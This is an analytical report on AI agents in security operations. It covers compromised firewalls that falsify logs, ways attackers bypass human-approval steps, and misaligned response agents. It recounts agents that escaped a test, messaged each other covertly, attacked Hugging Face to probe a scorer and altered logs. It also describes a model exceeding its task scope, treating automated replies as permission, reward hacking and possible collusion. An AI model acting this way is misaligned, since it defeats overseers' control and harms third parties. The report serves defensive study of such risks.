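Attackers have also targeted devices from vendors other than Cisco and Sophos. In January 2024, CISA gave federal agencies about two days to disconnect their Ivanti VPN gateways, after attackers exploited several flaws in them. CISA's own systems were among those compromised. The agency later warned that attackers could evade Ivanti's integrity checker, which customers were using to find out whether their gateways had been compromised.

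Attackers also target the vendors. In October 2025, F5, whose BIG-IP devices manage application traffic for many large organizations, disclosed that state-sponsored intruders had stolen source code and information about flaws it had not yet fixed. CISA issued another emergency directive that day. That autumn, SonicWall, another firewall maker, admitted that intruders had taken the backed-up firewall settings of every customer using its cloud backup service. It later attributed the theft to a state-sponsored group.

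CISA issues emergency directives after an attack has begun. In February 2026, it tried to prevent future attacks by issuing Binding Operational Directive 26-02, which covers edge devices that their makers no longer support. Federal civilian agencies had three months to inventory the devices on CISA's list. They have 12 months to remove those already past the end of support and 18 months to remove the rest, and within two years they need a process for continuously finding such devices.

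As of December 2026, the inventory deadline had passed but the first removal deadline was still two months away. The rule deals well with the firewalls RayInitiator infected, because new hardware would have had Secure Boot. It would not have stopped Firestarter, which infected models Cisco still supported. It also doesn't bind private companies, and a small business may keep a working firewall for ten years because replacing it costs money and brings no visible benefit.

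### False data and ignored orders

These campaigns matter for automated response because a SOC tool may use the firewall's records as evidence. Line Viper removed selected log messages and falsified an integrity check. The NCSC analysis doesn't mention any AI tool, so the effect on one is an inference, though a small one. Even a very good model that reads the firewall's logs can't analyze a connection that never appears in them.

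An attacker could also add false entries. If a compromised firewall reported that the payroll server was sending data to a known criminal address, an AI agent that trusted the report might isolate the server, and each of its steps would look correct to a reviewer. Nobody has reported this in the ArcaneDoor attacks. Spies who want to stay hidden have little reason to cause such a disruption, but an attacker planning sabotage might want to.

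Comparing the firewall's log with records from sensors on the computers would help, because a connection that the sensors recorded but the log lacks is a warning sign. Cisco Talos advises treating gaps in logging and unexpected restarts as suspicious, although Line Viper's selective suppression of log entries makes such gaps harder to spot.

A compromised firewall may also fail to carry out commands. Darktrace's software can have a Cisco firewall block an address without human approval, but an intruder in control of that firewall could presumably let the traffic through while the firewall reports success. This is also an inference. There is stronger evidence that an attacker can get around a disabled account, because Line Viper let chosen devices bypass the VPN's login checks. An attacker using this bypass could still connect to the VPN after a SOC disabled a stolen account at the identity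 provider.

Isolating a computer depends less on the firewall, since the sensor on the computer does the blocking. But the isolation order usually travels from the vendor's cloud through the firewall. An intruder who controls the firewall could block the order by dropping the sensor's connection, even without being able to read it. A SOC that tests its blocks from a separate machine would at least discover the failure.

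### Stored credentials and the wrong kind of restart

An AI agent that changes firewall rules needs a password, key or certificate to log in. Line Viper recorded the commands that administrators typed and captured traffic in three protocols that carry login information. The Record reports that, in the US agency's case, Line Viper gave the attackers access to administrator credentials, certificates and private keys on the Firepower device.

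An agent that logs in to a compromised firewall could expose its own credentials, though no public report describes this happening. If the same credentials work on 40 firewalls, the intruder might control all 40. The system that stores the agent's credentials is an equally attractive target, as BeyondTrust's key was. Giving the agent a separate, short-lived credential for each firewall, with permission only to add temporary blocks, would limit the damage.

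A suspected compromise of the firewall itself is a poor case for unattended response. Cisco (2025) describes the signs in its detection guide as reasons to investigate, not conclusive evidence. One later sign of Firestarter was a running process called lina_cs, but Cisco found that a legitimate process with that name sometimes gets stuck, and warned that the attackers could change the name. Software that disconnected every firewall running a process with that name would cut off some offices whose firewalls were healthy and could miss infected firewalls.

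Restarting the firewall could easily make things worse, even though it seems milder. It would destroy the evidence of Line Dancer, and an ordinary restart triggers Firestarter to save itself. A person who had read the latest advisory would know to disconnect the firewall and leave it running, but a playbook written in 2023 would not include that instruction. Disconnecting the firewall might also cut the SOC's own connection to everything behind it.

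## The dispute over human approval of response actions

Both sides of this dispute accept that software should act alone in some cases and wait for human approval in others. Microsoft wants customers to leave automatic attack disruption on but lets them exempt particular accounts and computers. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, wants people to approve serious actions, though it also sees a use for AI that runs playbooks at machine speed. They disagree mostly about the cases in between, such as when an administrator's account appears to have been stolen at 2 a.m.

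### The case for acting first

The main argument against requiring human approval is that people respond too slowly. In the summary of its 2026 Digital Defense Report, Microsoft (2026) tells security teams to prepare for attackers and defenders who both work at machine speed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, the report found that AI has cut the time attackers need for several steps after a break-in from days to minutes, including finding passwords, moving to other computers and copying data out. Robert Enderle, an IT consultant, told CSO Online that human response times are effectively obsolete, because an intruder may already be encrypting files when an analyst first sees a warning.

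"Days to minutes" doesn't specify how long a typical intruder takes to spread from the first computer. The same report, Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026), puts the median time from discovery of a software flaw to a working attack at well below 24 hours. That figure matters for how fast companies patch, but it indicates little about how long an analyst has once somebody is inside.

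Microsoft also reports that people still choose targets and make operational decisions in most campaigns it observes, and that intrusions run by AI remain rare. Two AI models took over an entire simulated company network in a 32-step attack, but the network had no defenders. Microsoft expects the remaining limits to fade soon.

Some attacks move too fast for a human to approve the response. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Attacks Surge as Microsoft Process 100 Trillion Signals Daily* mentions a February 2025 attack on a shipping firm in which ransomware stopped 68 seconds after it began encrypting, barely enough time for an analyst to read the alert.

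Thin staffing makes the delay much longer. A SOC that works 40 hours a week is empty for 76% of the week, and staffing one position around the clock takes more than four full-time people, before accounting for holidays and illness. Attackers seem to know this. The Akira intruders were active on a Sunday evening, and the Kaseya attack began just before a holiday weekend. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute considers automatic isolation most important for organizations with under-resourced security teams, but he adds that they must tune it carefully. These teams may lack the time to do so.

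Supporters also argue that a mistake does little harm if it can be reversed. This argument is strong for laptops but much weaker for a server that loses orders while it is offline. Enderle adds that isolating a computer preserves the evidence in its memory, which cutting the power would destroy.

Many of those arguing for faster, more autonomous response have a commercial interest in it. Rob Lefferts, a Microsoft executive, urged security teams to "be prepared to go faster" while the company was promoting its security agents, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Rob Lefferts On Rise Of AI Attacks*. His colleague Vasu Jakkal called the future of security "ambient and autonomous" in ITPro's *Observability will be key to agentic AI safety, says Microsoft Security exec*. Protiviti (2026), a consultancy that runs incident exercises for clients, writes that automatic account disablement and rapid isolation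 "must become the norm". Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, argues for taking AI "off the leash".

The commercial interest is a reason to be careful with their numbers, but not to dismiss the argument. The Australian Signals Directorate has no such product to sell, and its *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) lists running several playbooks at once, at machine speed, among the ways AI could help during an incident.

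### The case for approval

Cyber security agencies and some researchers worry most about wrong actions that stop a business. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, describes a hypothetical agent with broad access to company computers. An insider asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. A person approving each action separately would probably have stopped the log cleanup.

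Vendors argue that their automatic response software is precise and that customers can reverse its actions. Neither argument addresses deleted logs. However, there is little public evidence that automatic response has caused large outages. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 came from a vendor's update rather than from an automatic response.

The second worry is that an attacker could provoke the response on purpose, as Enriquez did when he induced Defender to lock out his whole test network. An analyst asked to disable the last of eighteen accounts would surely hesitate. But attackers can deceive people too, and Scattered Spider regularly talks help-desk staff into resetting passwords. The system-wide limits that Enriquez recommends would stop some induced lockouts even when no analyst is on duty.

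The third argument is accountability. According to a legal commentary published by Mondaq, Microsoft's 2026 report says that every agent must have a human "to answer for it". The commentary adds that different people may build, request and administer an agent, and that naming one of them achieves little unless that person can suspend the agent or reduce its access.

This seems right, and it supports giving every agent an owner with real authority, but it doesn't show that the owner has to approve each isolation. A hospital's security chief can answer for a rule that isolates infected laptops automatically, much as she answers for decisions her night staff make without calling her.

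### Whether approval catches mistakes

The same Microsoft report calls overreliance on human review "a systemic risk", partly because the system an attacker can manipulate often determines when review is requested.

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to request approval before any "high-impact" action. An intruder plants a line in a log describing the payroll server as an unused test machine. The agent relies on that line, classifies isolating the server as low-impact, and isolates it without requesting approval, so even an excellent analyst would have no chance to stop it.

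The remedy is to have ordinary code, rather than the agent, trigger the approval request. If the code holds every attempt to isolate a listed server until a person approves it, text planted to manipulate the agent can't prevent the request. CrowdStrike's pause before sensitive tools and Intune's approval policies appear to work this way, so Microsoft's criticism applies much less to them. The criticism isn't a reason to let agents act alone, since a manipulated agent with no approval step is worse.

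Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) summarizes a year of simulated attacks by the company's testers on deployed AI agents. The failure they exploited most consistently was the bypassing of human approval. They wore reviewers down with requests, manipulated whether the agent asked for approval at all, or split an action into steps that each looked harmless. In several tests, the attack needed no human interaction after someone had started the agent.

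The summary describes the frequency as "very high" but gives no percentage. The summary covers agents in general, so the rate for SOC products could be quite different.

Approval requests may also mislead reviewers. An agent that writes its own description might call an order to delete backups "routine cleanup." Microsoft recommends generating the description from the commands the agent will run, and splitting combined actions before asking for approval. It also recommends watching for unusual numbers of requests, which could mean someone is trying to exhaust the reviewer.

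Reviewers can become fatigued even when no attacker is trying to wear them down. ASD lists "oversight fatigue" and overreliance on AI among the risks of using AI in defence, and most respondents in Vectra AI's survey had overlooked an important alert. Analysts could easily overlook approval requests too.

Suppose an analyst receives 120 requests in an eight-hour shift, or one every four minutes, and the software is right in 114 cases. If she approved everything without looking, she would still be right 95% of the time, so she would get little warning that she had stopped paying attention. If she properly checks one request in ten and approves the rest, she catches an average of 0.6 of the six mistakes, while all 114 correct actions are delayed until she approves them.

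A reviewer who gets six requests a shift could spend over an hour on each, which is probably the best argument for asking for approval less often. Canale's simulation assumed that reviewers made no mistakes, so it can't show how much a heavy load would reduce the advantage of human review.

### Grading actions by their consequences

The usual compromise is to require approval only for actions with serious consequences. Microsoft recommends approval tiers based on how reversible an action is and on its "blast radius", or how much it could affect. In a SOC, the blast radius depends on how many computers the action affects and how important they are.

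A simple calculation helps explain the tiers. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, M the cost of acting wrongly, and D the extra damage from waiting for a person. Acting immediately has the lower expected cost when pD is greater than (1 − p)M, which is the same as:

p > M / (M + D)

This assumes that the person eventually makes the right decision. If people also make mistakes, waiting is less attractive than the formula suggests.

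In a hypothetical case, an AI agent at a distribution company finds malware on a sales manager's laptop at 2 a.m., six hours before the first analyst arrives. A domain administrator's account has just logged in from the laptop, which is sending data to an unfamiliar address. The agent proposes isolating the laptop, disabling the account, and adding a firewall rule that blocks all outgoing traffic from the warehouse in case other machines are infected. The costs below are invented, but the differences between them are plausible.

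| Action | Cost if wrong (M) | Cost of waiting (D) | Act alone above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the laptop | $300 | $30,000 | 1% |
| Disable the administrator's account, with another one working | $2,000 | $200,000 | 1% |
| Disable the last working administrator's account | $500,000 | $200,000 | 71% |
| Block all outgoing traffic from the warehouse | $100,000 | $20,000 | 83% |

The software should clearly isolate the laptop, preferably with a timer that releases it if nobody confirms the attack. But no sensible company would set the threshold for isolation as low as 1%, because 99 out of 100 isolations at that level would be wrong and employees would soon demand that someone switch the tool off.

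Disabling an administrator's account can be routine or disastrous, depending on whether somebody else can still get in. Before the agent can disable the account, ordinary code should check that another administrator's account works, and should phone the on-call manager if none does. The agent shouldn't make that check itself, since the intruder may have influenced its conclusions.

The firewall rule is poorly suited to running without human approval because it would stop the warehouse from booking deliveries. The first two actions have already dealt with the known infection, so waiting is less risky. The agent could instead block the one suspicious address for an hour. The wider rule should wait for a network administrator who knows what traffic the warehouse sends out overnight.

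These answers depend on staffing. If an analyst were on duty at 2 p.m. and replied within five minutes, waiting to isolate the laptop might cost only $600, which would raise the threshold from 1% to 33%. The company could reasonably require approval during the day and let the software act without it at night, as Darktrace's settings allow.

An organization that requires human approval has to decide what the software does when nobody responds to a request. If the software does nothing, an intruder can keep working until morning. If it acts anyway after, say, ten minutes, the approval requirement only delays the action, and an attacker who wants to trigger a lockout can wait.

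If the software only judges each action separately, attackers can exploit it with a series of harmless-looking steps, as Microsoft's testers did, so it also has to count actions over a period.

### Official guidance and binding rules

On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents, written with the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the US National Security Agency, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and their counterparts in Canada and New Zealand. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they also recommend human approval "where the cost of error is high", such as before resetting systems or deleting critical records. Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* adds that organizations should give agents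 more autonomy only as their security controls mature.

An agent that can isolate any computer in a company is hard to reconcile with that advice. But the guidance mainly concerns agents built on language models. Software that picks from a fixed list of responses, such as Defender's attack disruption, may fall largely outside it, even though either could mistakenly cut off the same server.

ASD's separate guidance on cyber defence, also from May, is more favorable to automation but less consistent. It supports running playbooks at machine speed with human oversight of high-impact decisions, but also calls for approval of "high impact or state-changing actions". Isolating a laptop changes its state, so taken literally, the guidance calls for approval of every isolation. ASD probably didn't mean that, but a cautious compliance department might read it that way.

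In July, after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its call for human approval of higher-risk actions. It added that organizations should be able to review, audit and, where necessary, reverse what agents do.

The joint guidance is advisory. NSA says organizations are "encouraged" to review it and adopt its measures, and NIST's 2025 publication on incident response also consists of recommendations. CISA's emergency directives on Cisco firewalls, by contrast, were binding on US federal civilian agencies and set deadlines.

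Australia's technical standard for government agencies comes closer to a binding rule on approval. *Agentic AI addendum statements whole AI lifecycle* says that oversight "must be maintained", but an agency can either have a person approve actions beforehand or let the system run by itself while people watch and intervene when needed. *Agentic AI addendum introduction* uses the weaker "should" for the same subject. Automatic isolation with an analyst watching would seem to satisfy either wording, though an agency would need somebody there to watch at night.

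The Mondaq commentary argues that the advice in Microsoft's 2026 report creates no legal standard, but makes it harder for a company to claim in court that it couldn't have foreseen that an attacker could manipulate an approval step. A company that lets an agent decide when to ask for approval might have to explain that choice after a breach.

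## Response authority held by a misaligned AI

The dispute over approval mostly concerns AI agents that make mistakes or that an attacker has manipulated. An agent could also do harm because it is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its operators didn't intend. For example, if developers reward an agent for clearing alerts quickly, it might learn to close difficult ones without investigating them. This is called reward hacking, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) illustrates it with an agent in a boat-racing game that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

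### From access to hacking skill

To carry out a large intrusion, an intruder usually has to run code on the victim's computers, obtain credentials that other systems accept, reach many machines, keep that access when defenders try to remove it, and prevent the defenders from noticing.

Security tools legitimately provide several capabilities that an attacker would otherwise have to gain by hacking. Live response runs scripts with high privileges, the console reaches every computer in the tenant, tamper protection keeps the sensor running, and anyone who can close alerts can hide an attack from analysts. An AI agent that already had this access would need much less hacking skill than an attacker without it to cause the same damage.

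Response authority makes the most difference for less capable models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong defenses and no deliberate weaknesses. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to obtain the secret that gave it administrative control of the research systems. It succeeded in all 12 runs, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But a model as weak as Sol could still cut off a payroll server if a SOC gave it a tool for isolating computers. For a model as capable as Astra, the same access would mainly save time and make its commands look like ordinary security work.

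Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection but no SOC. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore cautioned, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, that the result is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that a real attacker would first need to get into the network and then avoid or outpace its defenders. A misaligned response agent would already be inside the network and might be one of its defenders.

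### Which powers AI agents hold

The powers that would matter most to a misaligned agent are divided among AI agents, administrators and vendors.

| Power | Possible misuse | Who holds it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate computers and suspend accounts | Stop a business from working or lock out responders | Some AI agents, such as Kanati; others if the customer allows it |
| Close alerts | Hide activity from analysts | Some AI agents, such as Charlotte AI for low-risk alerts |
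| Run scripts through live response | Run code, copy data or destroy it | Human operators and fixed workflows; probably an AI agent if the customer connects one |
| Change firewall rules and permissions | Open a route into the network | Mostly administrators; some AI agents, usually after approval |
| Turn off tamper protection | Make the sensor easier to disable | Administrators of the console or device-management system |
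| Update sensors and their detection rules | Affect every customer at once | The vendor |

Isolation and account blocking don't let an agent read files or run code, so they are mainly useful for causing disruption. An agent could use them against the people trying to stop it. For example, if it disabled the accounts of the analysts on the night shift, each log entry would look like the containment of a stolen account.

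Permission to close alerts probably deserves more caution than it gets. A customer might grant it without much thought because closing an alert changes nothing on the network. But a misaligned agent with only this permission could let an attack continue by closing the related alerts, even though it couldn't start one.

The published descriptions of Perception, Charlotte AI, Purple AI and Kanati don't mention any single agent that has all six powers. A customer could still combine several of these powers in one agent by connecting it to an administrator's account.

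### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. The company ran the tests with reduced safeguards and intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

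The agents got around this by leaving messages for each other in Artifactory, an internal service they used to install software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research conducted the investigation.

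Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they assumed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

Many agents joined the attack despite recognizing that it was outside their task. In its recorded reasoning, one agent described the attack as "potentially outside intended scope". Another hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, and a fellow agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI uses this example to show that agents didn't consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. The same weakness could affect SOC products in which several agents share findings.

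These agents needed considerable hacking skill. They found Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, then used previously unknown flaws to run commands on the company's servers. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, and by July 19 they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. An agent with administrative rights in an EDR console could run commands on computers across a company without having to find any flaws.

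OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams noticed in late May that agents were using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't know how significant this was.

The outside investigation also had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. But OpenAI also says that its models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and a company has little reason to invent a failure like that.

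### AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before its public release. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, the model went outside the scope of its task to carry out a complete supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people use. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra still did this occasionally after AISI revised the instructions to explicitly limit the task to certain local systems.

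Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This is another reason to have ordinary code, rather than the model, enforce an approval rule.

AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and the model may have behaved differently if it noticed signs of a simulation. OpenAI says that in its own tests, Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. Both results could be correct because the tests differ, but neither shows how an Astra-based agent would behave in a SOC.

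Neither the Hugging Face attack nor AISI's tests involved a SOC product. Help Net Security's article lists two other incidents from 2026 but doesn't link either to a SOC product. Anthropic's Claude models got into three organizations' systems after a mistake left a test environment connected to the internet, and an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal. A short list in one news article doesn't rule out that a security agent has exceeded its scope, particularly since a vendor might not publicize such a case.

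How well the evidence applies to SOCs is also uncertain. The July agents had instructions to hack, weakened safeguards and some tasks that may have been impossible, while a triage agent does much more routine work. But some alerts are impossible to resolve from the available data, and OpenAI says that persistence on seemingly impossible tasks contributed to the July attack. A SOC could reduce this risk by letting its agent pass unresolved alerts to an analyst, and the agent's developers could help by not penalizing it for doing so.

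### Limits on a misaligned agent

A fixed list of tools is probably the most useful limit. But the July agents had no tool for talking to each other and no permission to use the internet, and they did both by exploiting a service OpenAI had provided for another purpose. A tool list works only if the model can't find a way around the software that enforces it, and this gets harder to guarantee as models get better at hacking.

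Tenant boundaries should confine the damage from a misaligned agent to one customer, but they help less when a service provider gives one agent access to 60 clients' tenants.

Separate logs make it harder for an agent to hide what it has done. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the July investigation, reports that the agents changed some activity logs they could reach, but the investigators didn't see them alter the original records behind the transcripts. A SOC can likewise store its agent's logs where the agent's account can't change them. Somebody still has to review those logs, which may be too long for people to read in full.

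Reversing the agent's actions works well for isolation, as long as someone still has a working account the agent can't disable. It doesn't help if the agent has sent confidential files outside the company.

METR's investigation and AISI's tests also provide no evidence that deployed security agents have harmful aims, since neither examined such an agent. Greenblatt reports that even the July agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and mostly tried to fool the scorer. This is somewhat reassuring about their motives, but the attack on Hugging Face still happened.

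### Microsoft's Guardian Agents

In October 2026, Microsoft advised companies not to rely on a model's good behavior. The Indian Express quotes Hayete Gallot, the head of Microsoft's security business, as writing that "frontier models, regardless of their origin, cannot be trusted". Frontier models are the most capable ones available. Gallot argues that developers train models to get results, which often leads to reward hacking, and don't optimize them for an organization's norms or judgment. She doesn't claim that the models are malicious. In Business Today's *'AI models cannot be trusted'*, she adds that companies' agents are "frequently overprivileged".

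Microsoft therefore recommends treating models as insider risks, like employees whose access would let them do serious harm through malice, a mistake or a stolen account. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* had made a similar argument in August. The comparison is useful because it directs attention to what an agent can do, whatever its motives. But it understates the danger that 50 copies of the same model might all misbehave in the same situation, whereas one employee's abuse of her access is little evidence that her colleagues would do the same.

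Microsoft's Nadim Abdo argues in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'* that a model shouldn't be "its own security authority" and that the controls on it must be out of its reach. Microsoft's product for this, Guardian Agents, uses AI agents to supervise other AI agents. It estimates each agent's risk from its activity and from signals such as identity and network data, then adjusts the agent's permissions. In an example from Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions*, an agent that processes expenses encounters suspicious instructions and attempts something unrelated. The system could stop the agent from approving expenses but still let it review them. If the risk kept rising, the system could isolate the agent or shut it down.

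A supervising agent also holds authority, and if Gallot is right about frontier models, a Guardian Agent built on one can't be trusted either. Windows Central's *New Microsoft guidance warns that “trusted” AI agents carry serious security* raises the question "Who watches the watchmen?" and describes the approach as AI fighting AI. A supervisor built on the same model as the agents it watches could easily share their blind spots, and Gallot warns that agents may collude.

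A Guardian Agent could also shut down a SOC's response agent by mistake during an attack, perhaps at night when no analyst is available to take over. An attacker might provoke this by planting suspicious instructions where the response agent will read them. Enriquez demonstrated a similar deliberate lockout with Defender, but it targeted people's accounts rather than the defensive software.

Microsoft responds to this risk by surrounding the models with fixed controls and leaving consequential decisions to people. The restrictions apply to the agent, not the employee it works for, so a mistake should usually interrupt a task without locking anyone out. The design is sensible, but fixed controls offer less protection if a model's risk estimate determines when they apply. Computer Weekly's *Guardian agents*, written in 2025 before Microsoft's announcement, warned that such agents "aren't a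 silver bullet" and should be one layer among several.

Microsoft also profits from selling this remedy. Infobae's *Lamentablemente, los modelos más avanzados no son confiables* (2026) points out that the company has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and wants customers to buy its supervision tools instead of relying on those developers' controls. Under30CEO's *AI Agent Security* (2026) relays a TechCrunch writer's criticism that the approach is self-serving, but defends its logic by comparing it to hiring an outside auditor. By that reasoning, a company that uses Microsoft's agents in its SOC should get its supervising agent from another vendor.

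Gallot also wants security systems to examine why an agent is acting, which requires more insight into the model. Such insight could be useful, because some of the July agents noted in their recorded reasoning that they were exceeding their scope. OpenAI is now spending more on monitoring its models' reasoning. To do the same, a customer's SOC would need the model's developer to share that reasoning, and developers may be reluctant. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but allowed them to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning.
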